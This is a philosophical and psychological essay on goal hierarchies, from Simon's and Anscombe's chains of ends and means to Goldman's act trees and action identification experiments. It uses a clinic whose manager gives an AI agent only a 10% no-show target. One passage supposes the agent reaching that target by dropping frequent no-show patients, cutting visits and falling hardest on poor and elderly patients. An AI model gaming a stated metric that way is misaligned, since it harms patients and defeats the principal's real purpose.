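# Means as ends: who chooses the subgoals when only the top-level goal is given

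## What does it mean to say that every means is also an end?

A goal hierarchy is an ordering of goals in which each lower goal serves one above it. A woman sets an alarm to catch a train, catches the train to reach an interview, and goes to the interview to get a job. Catching the train is a means to reaching the interview, and it is also the end for which she set the alarm. In general, any means to a higher goal is also an end for the steps below it. A subgoal is a goal that someone adopts as a means to a higher one. The claim that means are also ends appears in ethics, the study of organisations, psychology and several branches of artificial intelligence, and it matters most where one party states the goal and another works out how to reach it.

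Its best-known modern statement comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how organisations make decisions. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) describes a man walking to a mail box. He contracts his leg muscles to take a step, steps to get nearer the box, goes to the box to mail a letter, and mails the letter to tell somebody something. Each decision picks out a goal and a behaviour that suits it, and that goal may serve a more distant one, until the series reaches what Simon cautiously calls a "relatively final aim". Simonsen (1994), in a set of lecture notes titled *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes Simon's rule that each level of the hierarchy counts "as an end relative to the levels below it" and as a means to the levels above.

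Aristotle ordered the crafts in much the same way some 2,300 years earlier, in *Nicomachean Ethics*. Bridle-making falls under riding, and riding, like every other military action, falls under strategy, whose end is victory. Unlike Simon's rule, Aristotle's ordering also ranks the ends, since people pursue the lower for the sake of the higher and should therefore prefer the higher. It is an order of command as well, with politics at the top determining which sciences a state should study, who should learn them and how far.

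Defence analysts took up the idea after the Second World War. Analysts at RAND, a research corporation that advised the US Air Force, practised "systems analysis", which compared rival weapons and bases by what they cost and what they achieved. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, the RAND economist Charles Hitch (1960) held that there is "no essential difference" between the levels of a hierarchy of means and ends, and none between a means and an end. He concluded that an analyst can contribute at high levels as well as low ones, and often cannot help with a low-level objective without also examining the one above it.

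His colleague Albert Wohlstetter had made a similar point in a lecture two years before, under the motto "One man's means is another man's objective". Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, wrote the chain in symbols:

$$\dots \to O_{i-2} \to O_{i-1} \to O_i \to O_{i+1} \to O_{i+2} \to \dots$$

Each $O$ is an objective, and each arrow means that the item on the left serves the item on the right. One team's objective might be an airborne radar that scans 70 degrees to each side. The radar serves a fire control system, which serves an interceptor aircraft, which serves the defence of a bomber wing. The radar team has to treat the 70 degrees as fixed, or it would never get its work done, but people working on the higher objectives can reconsider the figure. An aircraft that turns more tightly could make do with a narrower scan, and local missiles might protect the bombers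 without an interceptor.

### Two readings

All these writers describe the same structure, but it is less clear what follows from it. On a relational reading, "means" and "end" work like "tenant" and "landlord". A woman who rents a house and lets out a room is both, to different people, but renting and letting are still different things. The words name positions in a chain, and goals may also differ in other ways. On a stronger reading, means and ends differ only in position. If a goal were considered apart from its chain, nothing about it would show whether it had been someone's means or final purpose.

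Simon's rule requires only the relational reading, while Hitch's sentence, taken literally, asserts the stronger one. The economist Murray Rothbard's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* shows that one can accept the relational reading without accepting the stronger one. It treats the distinction between means and ends as logically necessary in all purposive action, and also grants that some routes of action become ends in themselves while remaining means to other ends.

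To state the relational reading exactly, take a chain $g_1 \to g_2 \to \dots \to g_n$, in which someone pursues each goal for the sake of the next. A goal is a means if another goal follows it, and an end if another goal precedes it. Every goal from $g_2$ to $g_{n-1}$ is therefore both, but $g_1$ is only a means and $g_n$ is only an end. So the claim that every means is also an end fails at $g_1$, and its converse, that every end is also a means, fails at $g_n$.

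Aristotle argued that there must be a highest end, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". This shows at most that each chain of ends stops somewhere, not that all chains stop at the same goal. Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle himself leaves room for several final ends before he settles on happiness. In the same passage he sorts ends in a way that poses a problem for the stronger reading. He says that people want wealth and tools only for what these bring. They want honour and pleasure partly for the sake of happiness, but would choose them even if nothing followed. They want happiness only for itself. Wealth and honour can therefore both be one step below happiness and still differ, because people would still want honour if it had no further use, but would no longer want wealth.

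A defender of the stronger reading could answer that honour belongs to two chains, one that continues to happiness and one that ends with honour itself, whereas wealth never comes last in any chain. Position would then explain the difference between them after all. But honour ends the second chain because people care about it for itself, and the stronger reading was supposed to avoid relying on that fact. It may be safer to deny that chains have fixed tops, as the dots on the right of Wohlstetter's formula suggest. A radar engineer can accept this, since an engineer can work to a specification without anyone having settled what the Air Force is finally for. Aristotle would still ask what makes any item in an endless series worth pursuing. It remains in dispute whether terminal goals, which someone pursues for their own sake, differ in kind from instrumental goals, which someone pursues because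 they help to reach another goal.

The bottom of the chain raises a smaller difficulty. Simon's walker does nothing else in order to contract his leg muscles, so on the relational reading contracting them is a means but not an end. It could still be an end in the loose sense of something aimed at, as when a patient tries to tense a thigh for a physiotherapist. On the stronger reading, the lowest act is special only in coming first. This reading has some support here, because the lowest act changes with skill. Simon mentions a typist whose finger goes to the right key by reflex at the sight of a letter on the page. A beginner has to look for the key first, so striking it is an end for the beginner but the first step in the chain for the trained typist.

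### A clinic with too many missed appointments

Suppose patients miss 20% of the appointments at a clinic. The manager tells an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out tasks through the clinic's booking and messaging systems, to cut this to 10%, and gives no other instruction. The agent could send reminders, open evening sessions, ask for deposits that patients lose if they don't show up, or drop the patients who miss most often.

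Real clinics do most of these things. Ratnapradipa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional analysis of primary care clinics’ policies*, surveyed all 577 primary care clinics in Nebraska and heard back from 117. Of those, 74.8% phoned patients to remind them and 36.9% had evening hours. Among urban clinics, 43.9% dropped patients, compared with 22.6% of rural ones. The survey did not ask about deposits, but 17.1% of urban clinics and 3.8% of rural ones charged a similar fee for missed appointments. Only about one clinic in five replied, so the percentages are a rough guide to how common each practice is, but they show that none of the options is far-fetched.

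Once the agent settles on reminders, reminding patients becomes an end that needs means of its own. Someone or something has to make the calls, on some day, from some list. *The Impact of Staff-Performed Reminder Call Timing on Appointment Attendance* (Chan, Deeb and Zainah, 2026) describes an infectious diseases clinic in Rhode Island that had made these choices. Automated calls went out first, and staff then rang the patients who had not confirmed. The clinic saw no benefit when staff rang one day ahead, so it moved the calls to two or three days ahead to give patients more notice. For the staff member making the calls, getting through the list is the end. The calls made one day ahead show that a clinic can achieve such an end without getting any closer to the goal above it.

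The agent's options differ in their effects, even though a diagram of the hierarchy shows each one as an arrow pointing to "10% missed". Suppose the clinic books 1,000 appointments a month and patients miss 200 of them. If reminders turn half of those missed appointments into visits, 100 are still missed and 900 visits take place. If the clinic instead drops a group of patients who together booked 150 appointments and missed 115, it has 850 appointments left, of which 85 are missed, again exactly 10%. But only 765 visits take place, fewer than the 800 before the change, unless other patients take the free slots.

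The options also affect different people. Ellis and colleagues, in a Scottish study summarised in *Exploring the Causes of Missed Appointments at Ibra Hospital*, analysed the records of 550,083 general practice patients over three years. Poorer patients, people aged 16 to 30 and people over 90 were more likely than others to miss several appointments, the over-90s at 2.2 times the rate of the comparison group. A rule against repeatedly missing appointments would affect these groups most. *Factors influencing repeated non-utilized healthcare appointments* reports on a Saudi outpatient service that closes a patient's file after three missed appointments; one patient there asked for five chances, "because we can't predict life's circumstances". Reminders help people who forget, but *Global Predictors of Appointment Non-Adherence in Primary Care Settings*, a systematic review, also lists lack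 of transport and long waits between booking and visit, which a phone call does little to fix. A deposit could make matters worse for some patients, since the Nebraska clinics named money more often than any other barrier to timely care.

The size of the target matters too. The Jane H. Booker Family Health Center lengthened its laboratory hours, set up a central contact centre, brought in social work and financial help, and kept patients with the same clinicians. *Novel Strategies to Reduce Patient No-Show Rates* reports that the center's average rate of missed appointments fell by 33.8% in relative terms between 2022 and 2023. A fall of that size would take the manager's clinic from 20% to about 13%. A before-and-after comparison at one centre cannot show what caused the change, but an agent that took the result as typical would conclude that such measures were not enough to meet the target,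 and would still consider deposits and exclusions.

Simon knew that the means-end hierarchy hides differences like these. Simonsen quotes him on its limitations, including that it "obscures the comparative element in decision-making" and fails to separate facts from values. Simon also thought that it neglects time. His remedy was to list the possible strategies, work out all the consequences of each, and compare the full sets. For the clinic, that means checking that both plans hit 10%, but also comparing 900 visits with 765 and asking who makes them.

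The manager is the principal, the person for whom someone else carries out the task. The agent is the executor, which carries out the task and fills in what the principal left open. Its discretion is the range of choices that her instructions leave to it, which here is very wide. An operative end is any end, at any level, that actually guides what happens, whoever chose it. If the agent decides that staff should reach every unconfirmed patient two days ahead, that becomes an operative end at the clinic, even if the manager never hears of it.

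The 10% is the top-level goal only in the sense that it is the highest goal the manager stated. She presumably wants it for the sake of something else, and which means are good depends on what that is. Wohlstetter gives the example of traffic police, who can hide and ambush speeding drivers or patrol in plain sight. Ambush is probably better if the city wants to punish as many speeders as possible or to collect fines. If it wants fewer accidents, visible patrols may well do more. Similarly, dropping unreliable patients might serve a manager who worries about idle doctors, provided that others fill the slots, but it would defeat the purpose of one who wants sick people to be seen.

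Organisations have always left some choice of ends to subordinates. In Simon's example of an army, the major decides where the machine gunner takes his stand and what his objective will be, and the gunner does the rest. Simon insisted that people at every level of an organisation go on making decisions after its general purpose is fixed. He also called the choice of final goals a matter of value and the choice of how to implement them a matter of fact. If that holds for the clinic, the agent has only factual questions to settle. The manager has fixed one number, and the agent will choose the reminders or the deposits, the hours, any rule for exclusion, and the ends that each of these sets for the steps beneath it. Has she then delegated the choice of most of the clinic's ends, or did she make that choice herself when she named the goal?

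## How do the descriptions of a single action form a chain of ends and means?

To count the ends that the clinic manager may have delegated, we have to tell one end from another, which is harder than it looks. When the agent texts a patient, it is also reminding her of her appointment, making her more likely to turn up, and slightly reducing the share of missed appointments. Yet sending the text is the only thing that happens at the clinic. Philosophers of action have argued since the 1950s about how such descriptions are related, usually with examples in which somebody moves an arm.

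The best-known example comes from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man moves his arm up and down, working a pump that replenishes the water supply of a house. The water contains poison, so he is poisoning the people who live there. If we ask why he is doing each thing, the answer is the next description of his action. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to replenish the supply, and replenishes the supply to poison the inhabitants.

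The answers form an in-order-to series, the chain of descriptions one gets by repeatedly asking why someone is doing something. Anscombe labels the four descriptions A to D and orders them so that each after the first gives an intention with which the man does what the previous one describes. The last also gives an intention with which he does any of the others, so he moves his arm in order to pump and also in order to poison. Pumping (B) and replenishing (C) are each an end for what comes before and a means to what comes after, like the middle steps of Simon's walk to the mail box. But Simon's man contracts his muscles, walks and posts his letter one after another, whereas the man at the pump does all four things by working one handle.

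The series depends on taking "Why?" as a question about a person's reasons, which is the sense Anscombe means. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from two others. When a man suddenly leaves a lecture, someone who asks "Why?" wants his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee. When the lights go out, the person asking wants a cause, such as a blown fuse. When someone reports that the cafeteria is serving French fries, the person asking may want evidence, such as a sign that said so. Anscombe counts an act as intentional if the question about reasons applies to it. The question does not apply if the person did not know he was doing the thing or did it involuntarily, but it does apply if he answers "for no particular reason". The same act can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. In an example from the Routledge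 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

The knowledge condition is probably too strict. Speaks discusses a man who tries to make ten carbon copies at once and cannot tell until he checks whether all ten came out. If they did, he made ten copies intentionally, though he did not know at the time that he was doing it. The example is consistent with a weaker condition, that he must be doing at least one thing he believes he is doing. Similarly, the man at the pump can be sure that he is pumping but unsure whether the dose is strong enough.

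The series extends upward only as far as the person understands how one thing brings about the next. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) adds that the inhabitants are members of a government and that the man hopes its fall will usher in a utopia. He has a working idea of how pumping brings down the government but no idea how its fall leads to utopia, so he is bringing down a government and only hoping for a utopia. A clinic manager who vaguely trusts that fewer missed appointments will make the town healthier is in much the same position.

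In section 21 of her book, Anscombe criticises Aristotle's argument for a highest end because it moves too quickly from the claim that every chain of ends and means stops somewhere to the claim that they all stop at the same place. She also rejects the premise that people always act with some end in view, since they do some things for no particular reason. She keeps the weaker claim that if people never acted for the sake of anything, there would be no such thing as intentional action. Speaks doubts this too, objecting that people in such a world might lack the concept of an intentional action but still perform one.

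Read backwards, the same series answers the question "How?" The man is poisoning the inhabitants by replenishing their water supply, which he does by pumping, which he does by moving his arm. Anscombe noticed this reversal, but Ford (2017), in *The Representation of Action*, argues against her that the direction matters. An observer asks "Why?" to get an explanation of what somebody is doing, while a person who has to act asks "How?" to find a way of doing something. Ford holds that the standpoint of the person who has to act is prior. He points out that even a person who explains her own action is portraying herself as having thought in a certain way, and the portrait may not match the calculation that actually led her to act.

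Ford's distinction matters for anyone given only a goal. Once the man is at the pump, each "Why?" has a definite answer because he has already made his choices. Before he begins, "How?" has many answers, such as poisoning the food or carrying the water in buckets. The clinic manager has supplied only the last term of the series, so the agent begins with a "How?" that she has not answered.

### Act trees

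Anscombe's series is a single line, whereas the American philosopher Alvin Goldman used a fuller diagram, the act tree, to show all the acts that a person performs by performing one basic act. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a seminar handout, summarises his theory. Roughly, Goldman counts a type of act as basic if people can typically perform it at will without any specific knowledge of how to bring it about. Moving one's right arm and imagining a green field qualify, but proving Pythagoras's theorem does not, because one has to know that certain diagrams and formulas make up a proof. An act of a basic type is not always basic, as when somebody lifts his right arm with his left. Goldman therefore adds that a basic act must be intentional, and that the person must not do it by way of another intentional act of a basic type.

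In Goldman's terms, one act generates another if the person does the second by doing the first. He distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Kind of generation | What links the two acts | Example | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The first act has an effect | A woman flips a switch, the light comes on, and so she turns on the light | The agent sends a message, the patient remembers, and so the agent reminds her |
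| Conventional | A rule or custom makes the first act count as the second | A player moves a chess piece and so checkmates her opponent | The agent changes an entry in the booking system and so cancels an appointment |
| Simple | Some further fact holds | John jumps 18 feet and so outjumps Jim, who jumped 15 | The agent sends 300 reminders and so outdoes the staff, who sent 200 |
| Augmentation | The second act is a fuller description of the first | A man goes for a run and so goes for a run at a certain speed | The agent sends a message and so sends it at nine in the morning |

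Causal generation differs from causation. Flipping the switch causes the light to come on, but it does not cause the woman's act of turning on the light. An intentional act can also generate an unintentional one. If flipping the switch starts a fire, she has set the house on fire, though not intentionally.

Many chains mix these kinds. Millgram quotes a later example of Anscombe's in which a person puts ink on paper, and in doing so writes something, signs his name, joins a petition to a governor and keeps a promise to some conspirators. Most of these steps depend on conventions, and the person can sign or join without waiting for any later effect. A link in an act tree need not connect a means to an end. For example, John may not have jumped in order to beat Jim, and the agent does not send a message in order to send it at nine.

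### One act or many

Goldman holds that flipping the switch and turning on the light are two acts. Anscombe and the American philosopher Donald Davidson hold that they are one act under two descriptions, just as "the laptop" and "the computer on the desk" may describe one machine. Their view fits common sense, since it seems odd that a person could perform dozens of acts by flipping one switch. It also easily explains why the supposed acts are so closely connected.

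Goldman's side relies on the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. When John kills Smith by pulling a trigger, pulling the trigger causes the gun to go off, but it sounds wrong to say that killing Smith does. The times may also differ if Smith dies an hour later, and Anscombe raises the same difficulty about when the man at the pump poisons anybody. A defender of the single act can reply to the first point that the killing consisted in pulling the trigger, so the killing did make the gun go off, however strange that sounds.

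Goldman also argues that John killed Smith by means of pulling the trigger, but did not pull the trigger by means of killing Smith. Since nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, he concludes that these are two acts. To resist this, defenders of Anscombe's view have to treat "by means of" as a relation between an act under one description and the same act under another. That seems defensible, since her A–D order was an order of descriptions from the start. But it changes what it means for one thing to be both a means and an end. On her view, "pumping" and the descriptions on either side of it all describe one action, which is a means or an end only under a description.

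Goldman counts at least four acts by the man at the pump and Anscombe counts one, but he has three ends on either view, because pumping, replenishing and poisoning each answer a "Why?" about an earlier description. So neither count of acts gives the number of ends. Goldman's total rises with every fuller description, so specifying that a message was sent at nine, in English, from the reception account adds several acts and perhaps no ends. Anscombe's total would let an agent that had made fifty choices describe itself as having done one thing. The ends to count are the descriptions under which the executor was acting for a reason, and experiments are needed to find out which of these a person has in mind at the time.

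### Side effects

An act tree also has room for things that a person does knowingly but not for the sake of anything. Suppose the pump handle squeaks and wakes a child next door:

```
moving his arm -- pumping -- replenishing the supply -- poisoning the inhabitants
                     \
                      waking the child
```

The man wakes the child by pumping, and he may know it. But waking the child is neither his end nor a means to poisoning anyone, so a series that lists only his means and ends would leave it out.

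Anscombe changes her example so that the poisoning is no longer a means to the man's end. The man now knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, an answer that doesn't make the poisoning intentional. He pumps for his wages and foresees the deaths, although he moves his arm exactly as the assassin did. The assassin could offer the same excuse, and Anscombe goes on to ask whether people can determine what they intend just by what they say. An earlier condition of hers helps distinguish the two men. Nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first will not bring about the second. If both men learned that a new filter removes the poison, the assassin would no longer have a reason to pump, but the hired man would carry on until the end of his shift.

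The filter test also applies to the clinic. Suppose the agent reaches 10% by dropping the patients who miss most often. The rate falls because these patients no longer book. Some of them may end up without a doctor, but the rate would fall just as far if they all found another clinic. Dropping them is therefore the means, and their loss of care is a side effect, so a manager would not find it in a list of the agent's subgoals.

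People seem to use this distinction when they judge one another. The American legal scholar John Mikhail devised two versions of a story in which a bystander can divert a train from five people onto a side track that loops back to the main line. Diverting it saves the five only because something heavy on the loop slows the train. In the first version the heavy thing is a man, and in the second it is an object with a man standing in front of it, who dies. According to *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants judged the killing impermissible 52% of the time in the first version and 38% in the second, a modest difference. The paper adds that the distinction is hard to maintain because the bystander can foresee the man's death in the second version, so it is easy to see it as part of the plan.

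Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, tested whether act trees capture how people represent such cases. They treated the trees as hypotheses about what people have in mind and checked them with linguistic probes, in which words such as "by" and "in order to" can reveal structure. It sounds right to say that the man poisons the inhabitants by pumping, but wrong to say that he pumps by poisoning them, or that he pumps in order to wake the child.

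The first of six studies by Levine and colleagues used two classic moral dilemmas, and the responses supported the trees. Three further studies explored possible explanations for some findings that the trees had not predicted. The fifth applied the method to a less familiar case, to show how experiments could settle disputes about how people represent an action. In the sixth, they argued that their method captures these representations better than an alternative does. This is reasonable evidence that people organise actions in something like a tree. It is less certain that the tree drives their moral judgment, because in a separate experiment the answers to "by" and "in order to" questions did not relate to moral judgments as the theory predicts.

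### Is there a lowest level?

Goldman's tree starts from a basic act. The American philosopher Michael Thompson thinks that no action is basic in the sense of having no smaller actions as parts. As Millgram summarises him, Thompson takes actions to consist of smaller actions, much as a computer procedure calls subroutines. The comparison is limited, because a working program eventually reaches routines that call nothing further.

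To push the pump handle all the way down, the man pushes it halfway, and to push it halfway, he pushes it a quarter of the way. We can explain why he is pushing it a quarter of the way by saying that he is pushing it all the way down, so the quarter-push looks intentional. The quarter-push is also the end for which he pushes the handle an eighth of the way. These smaller pushes are parts of the full push, not new descriptions of it, because the quarter-push finishes before the full push does.

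If Thompson is right, the exception at the bottom of the goal hierarchy disappears. Simon's walker would have done some smaller act in order to contract his leg muscles, and a still smaller one in order to do that, so the series would have no first member.

Anscombe's test gives some reason to doubt this. The man surely knows that he is pushing the handle halfway. But if somebody asked why he was pushing it the first hundredth of a millimetre, he could reply that he didn't know he was, and the question would then not apply. A follower of Thompson might answer that the man knows this implicitly, as part of knowing that he is pushing the handle down. But then these extra ends come with the push, and nobody has to choose them. An executor who decides to make a phone call has not also made endless decisions about how to move a finger. So even if Thompson's regress is real, it would not add to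 what a principal delegates.

### The director who cannot see the site

In all these cases, one person both decides and acts. In section 45, Anscombe separates the two by imagining a man who directs a project without seeing it. He knows what the workers are doing because he has ordered it, and she calls this practical knowledge. But how can it be knowledge if nobody carries out the orders?

An earlier example of hers suggests part of an answer. A man goes round a shop with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, he has bought the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in his record. The director's orders are like the shopper's list. If he orders a brick wall and the builders put up a wooden one, the mistake is in the work. Still, it would be a stretch to say he knew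 what was happening at the site.

Suppose a director is having a house built. He can explain why there is a wall between the kitchen and the hall, because he ordered one. If someone asks him why the cement mixer is by the gate, or why the bricklayer started from the left, he will reply that he didn't know about it, and by Anscombe's test the question then does not apply to him. Only the builders intend the work under those descriptions. Both the director and the builders intend it as "building a house" and "putting up the kitchen wall", provided the builders know what they are working on. If the director secretly wants the house in order to block a neighbour's view, the builders block the view without intending to.

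On Goldman's scheme, the director and the bricklayer have separate act trees. The director's starts with speaking, which by convention counts as giving an order, and the order causes a wall to go up. The bricklayer's starts with movements of her hands. Both trees include the wall going up, and the more detailed the orders are, the more descriptions the trees share. The director's practical knowledge would cover everything on the site only if he ordered everything, including the position of the cement mixer.

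The clinic manager is close to the opposite extreme, since she has given only one order, for 10%. She can explain why the clinic is reducing missed appointments. But if she has heard nothing more and someone asks why it is phoning patients two days ahead or refusing bookings from a man of 91, she can only answer that she didn't know it was. By Anscombe's test, she is not doing these things intentionally. She may still be to blame for them because, as Speaks suggests, people can be responsible for unintended effects that they should have foreseen. If the agent sent her a report every evening, she would know about the calls and refusals, but only in the way the detective knows what is in the basket.

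## At which level of the chain do people think they are acting?

Anscombe's series lists every end the man at the pump is working for, but it does not show which of them he has in mind while he moves the handle. In the 1980s the American psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed action identification theory, which holds that people do what they think they are doing. A woman eating dinner might think of herself as chewing, overcoming boredom or gaining weight. According to *The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984), whichever description is uppermost in her mind serves as the template for what she does, even if she knows the others are also true.

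They call each description an act identity. One identity is higher than another if it makes sense to say that a person does the first by doing the second. A host prepares for guests by cleaning the house, and cleans the house by washing the floors. This is the same "by" that orders Goldman's act trees, and the psychologists cite him for it. Their own contribution is three principles about which identity will be uppermost:

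1. People keep an action going in terms of the identity they have in mind.
2. When a higher and a lower identity are both available, the higher one tends to take over. Someone who is winning a million dollars at a casino does not go on thinking of it as throwing dice.
3. When people can't keep the action going under the identity they have in mind, they tend to drop to a lower one. A practised cook can simply cook a meal, but a beginner may have to think about boiling water, or even about finding the kettle.

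The second and third principles have opposite effects, so over time people should settle at the highest level at which they can still manage the action.

A high-level identity may describe either why someone acts or only the effect of acting, so the theory is a rough account of which end a person is pursuing at a given moment. Eating can be identified as gaining weight, for example, though few people eat in order to gain weight. Likewise, the man's pumping can be identified as waking the child next door just as well as poisoning the inhabitants, though only the poisoning is his end. An experiment on act identities is therefore evidence about ends only if the identity changes what people go on to do.

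### How one end can replace another

The three principles together imply that when people turn their attention to a detail of what they are doing, they can come to see the whole action differently. Wegner and colleagues call this change emergence. For example, a man leaving for work finds the front door stuck, and for a moment he thinks only about opening it. When it gives way, the rush of air reminds him that he is also letting in fresh air, so he opens a window too.

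They found a similar sequence when they telephoned people at different stages of getting married. A month before the wedding, people tended to describe getting married as expressing their love. The day before, they tended to describe it in terms of details, such as hiring a photographer and getting a special outfit. A month after the wedding, those details were less common and a new high-level description, "getting problems", had become more common. The interviews show that the descriptions changed in this order, but not that thinking about the details caused the new description.

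To test for a cause, Wegner and colleagues had 61 students list either the things they did as part of going to college, such as studying, or the things they did as a result of it, such as preparing for a career. The students then read an invented newspaper article claiming either that college improves people's later sex lives or that it impairs them. On a scale from 3 to 21 measuring belief in the article, those who had listed details averaged about 11.6 and those who had listed results about 9.6. The difference was statistically significant and did not depend significantly on which version they had read. But a student who gave neutral answers throughout would have scored 12, so the first group was less sceptical than the second but still not convinced. People don't go to college to impair their sex lives, so the result concerns what they believe about an action more than what they are aiming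 at.

The second experiment is more useful here because it measured behaviour. Forty students who drank coffee daily each received a cup of decaffeinated coffee. Some drank from an ordinary cup, and the others from a cup fastened to a tin can full of rocks, which weighed half a kilogram and stood 20 centimetres high. A separate check with 32 students confirmed that the awkward cup made people think more about things like swallowing and lifting the cup. The coffee drinkers then filled in a leading questionnaire suggesting that coffee makes people either seek or avoid stimulation. Finally, they listened to music through headphones and set the volume on a scale from 1 to 7.

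Among students with the awkward cup, those who had read about seeking stimulation chose a mean volume of 5.47 and those who had read about avoiding it chose 4.03, so the suggestion did seem to affect what they did. Irritation with the cup would not explain this difference, since it should have pushed both groups the same way. With the ordinary cup, the order was reversed, with means of 4.22 and 5.20, though this difference was not significant. The theory does not predict this reversal, which accounts for part of the contrast between the two cups. With only 8 to 13 people in each group, the result is suggestive at best.

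If the effect is real, a diagram of ends and means leaves out one way that ends can change. The same means can serve several ends, so someone who has been concentrating on the means may return to a different end from the one she started with, without ever deciding to change. (This can happen even if she hasn't come to value the means for itself, which is another way for a goal to shift.) But an end can also keep its influence after it drops out of mind. Wegner and colleagues suggest that people may start with an identity for their action that guides them for only an instant, then attend to the details while still following the general plan. Asking a person what she is doing right now would then reveal one end and miss others, which Anscombe's repeated "Why?" might recover.

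### Skill and difficulty

The theory also implies that the best level to think at depends on how hard the person finds the action. Someone addressing a hostile audience should do better by attending to words and voice than by thinking about winning people over, while someone addressing friends should do better by thinking about winning them over. Earlier evidence for this was only correlational. Students who described a difficult exam as reading questions tended to do better than those who described it only in terms such as earning a grade, but their performance may have influenced how they described the exam.

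In Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza's *That's Easy For You to Say* (1989), 52 undergraduates each read the same prepared speech, which called for tougher penalties for cheating, to a video camera. Half believed that the students who would watch it favoured tougher penalties, and half believed that they opposed them. Within each half, the experimenters told some speakers to concentrate on being persuasive and the rest to watch for a red light that would blink when their voice was too weak. The light actually blinked ten times at random. Raters who didn't know the hypothesis counted stammers, "ums" and silences of more than two seconds.

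| Mean number of speech errors | Audience in favour | Audience opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker concentrates on persuading | 6.85 | 10.85 |
| Speaker monitors voice | 11.31 | 8.15 |

The pattern matches the theory's prediction, and the interaction between audience and instructions was significant. But when the two audiences were considered separately, only the difference for the friendly audience was reliable. The difference for the hostile audience, which is the more surprising claim, could easily be due to chance (p < .19). The speakers' ratings of their own anxiety fitted the theory better. On a 7-point scale, those who faced opponents rated their anxiety 5.42 if they were concentrating on persuasion and 3.71 if they were monitoring their voices. With a friendly audience, the ratings were 3.76 and 5.20, respectively.

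Vallacher and colleagues recognise that a blinking light is also a distraction, but a distraction should have hurt everybody, especially the speakers with the harder task. They also considered whether the light calmed nervous speakers by giving them an excuse for doing badly. That could explain why it helped with opponents but not why it did harm with friends. One group saw the light and the other was told to persuade, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

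All 52 students read the same words, but some were trying to persuade people and others were trying to keep their voices up. Outside the laboratory, people aren't assigned these ends, and which end they have in mind depends largely on experience. Wegner and colleagues cite several studies in which novices usually thought about their actions at low levels. According to the later paper, people also move to lower levels when an action is complex or takes a long time. So two people doing the same job can have different ends in mind, and one person's end can change as she learns the job.

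A typist may have trouble with the keys or with the spelling, so difficulty can also arise at more than one point in the same chain. Potts and Carlson (2022), in *What am I doing?*, separated the two with a task modelled on typing. Participants memorised letter sequences and reported them by moving a cursor to targets containing the letters. Small targets made aiming harder, and sequences that varied at random made remembering harder. Both kinds of difficulty affected how people described the action and how much control they felt they had over it. Some of the results differed from those of earlier studies of action identification. The design also exposes a gap in the third principle, which predicts that people drop to a lower level when an action goes wrong, but not how far they drop if the trouble lies in remembering. An experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan (2014), in *Naturalizing Sense of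 Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*, likewise indicated that people's sense of control depends on control over both the goal and the movements.

### Measuring the preferred level

Some people may favour one level whatever they are doing. Vallacher and Wegner (1989), in *Levels of Personal Agency*, measured this with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists 25 everyday actions and asks people to choose between a description of how each is done and one of why. For "making a list", the choices are "getting organized" and "writing things down", according to UBC Sauder's *Behavior Identification Form (BIF)*. Vallacher and Wegner treated the score as a dimension of personality and examined how it related to people's competence, whether they acted on plans or on impulse, and how far their actions reflected their view of themselves. Belayachi and Van der Linden,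 in *Individual differences in cognitive representations of action*, later linked such differences to the activation of goal concepts. If the preference is stable, two equally skilled people could do the same task with different ends in mind.

Researchers have since used the form to study construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially remote or unlikely. *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?*, a large experiment with a plan of analysis fixed in advance, found that people who thought about a day one year away gave somewhat more abstract answers than people who thought about the next day. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), a much larger project, found less support for the theory in four tests with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, the difference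 between the groups was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and for distance in space it was 0.04, compared with 0.55. Unlikelihood had almost no effect (0.03), and social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect (−0.27). Defenders of the theory have objected that many participants were inattentive.

These failures count mainly against construal-level theory. Vallacher and Wegner's principles are about ease and difficulty, not distance, and the project did not repeat the coffee or speech experiments. But the project casts some doubt on how psychologists measure abstraction, because pretests showed that the abstract and concrete answers also differed in how positive they sounded. Once the researchers allowed for this, the reversed effect of social distance disappeared. The Behavior Identification Form may have a similar problem. "Getting organized"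 sounds more like an achievement than "writing things down", so some respondents may be picking the more flattering answer.

### The person who gives the order

People also adapt their descriptions to the listener. Vallacher, Wegner and Frederick (1987), in *The Presentation of Self Through Action Identification*, asked 51 students to make a drawing based on a single digit, then gave them a made-up verdict from an art expert. The students then rated 44 descriptions of what they had done, believing that a stranger they were about to meet would see the ratings. Those who thought they had failed agreed more strongly with low-level descriptions, such as making pencil marks on paper, than those who thought they had succeeded (mean scores of 34.76 and 29.12). But the gap was reliable only when the stranger supposedly liked boastful people. In that case, students who thought they had succeeded agreed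 much less with the low-level descriptions, scoring 20.50 against 39.71 for those who thought they had failed.

A new staff member who phones the clinic's patients may think of the work as getting through the list, or just as finding the right phone number. The manager may think of it as cutting missed appointments. The theory gives some reason to expect this difference, since the manager meets none of the obstacles that would draw her attention to the details. But this is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a person who gave an order with the person who carried it out. The theory is also about how people think of their own actions, and the manager isn't making the calls.

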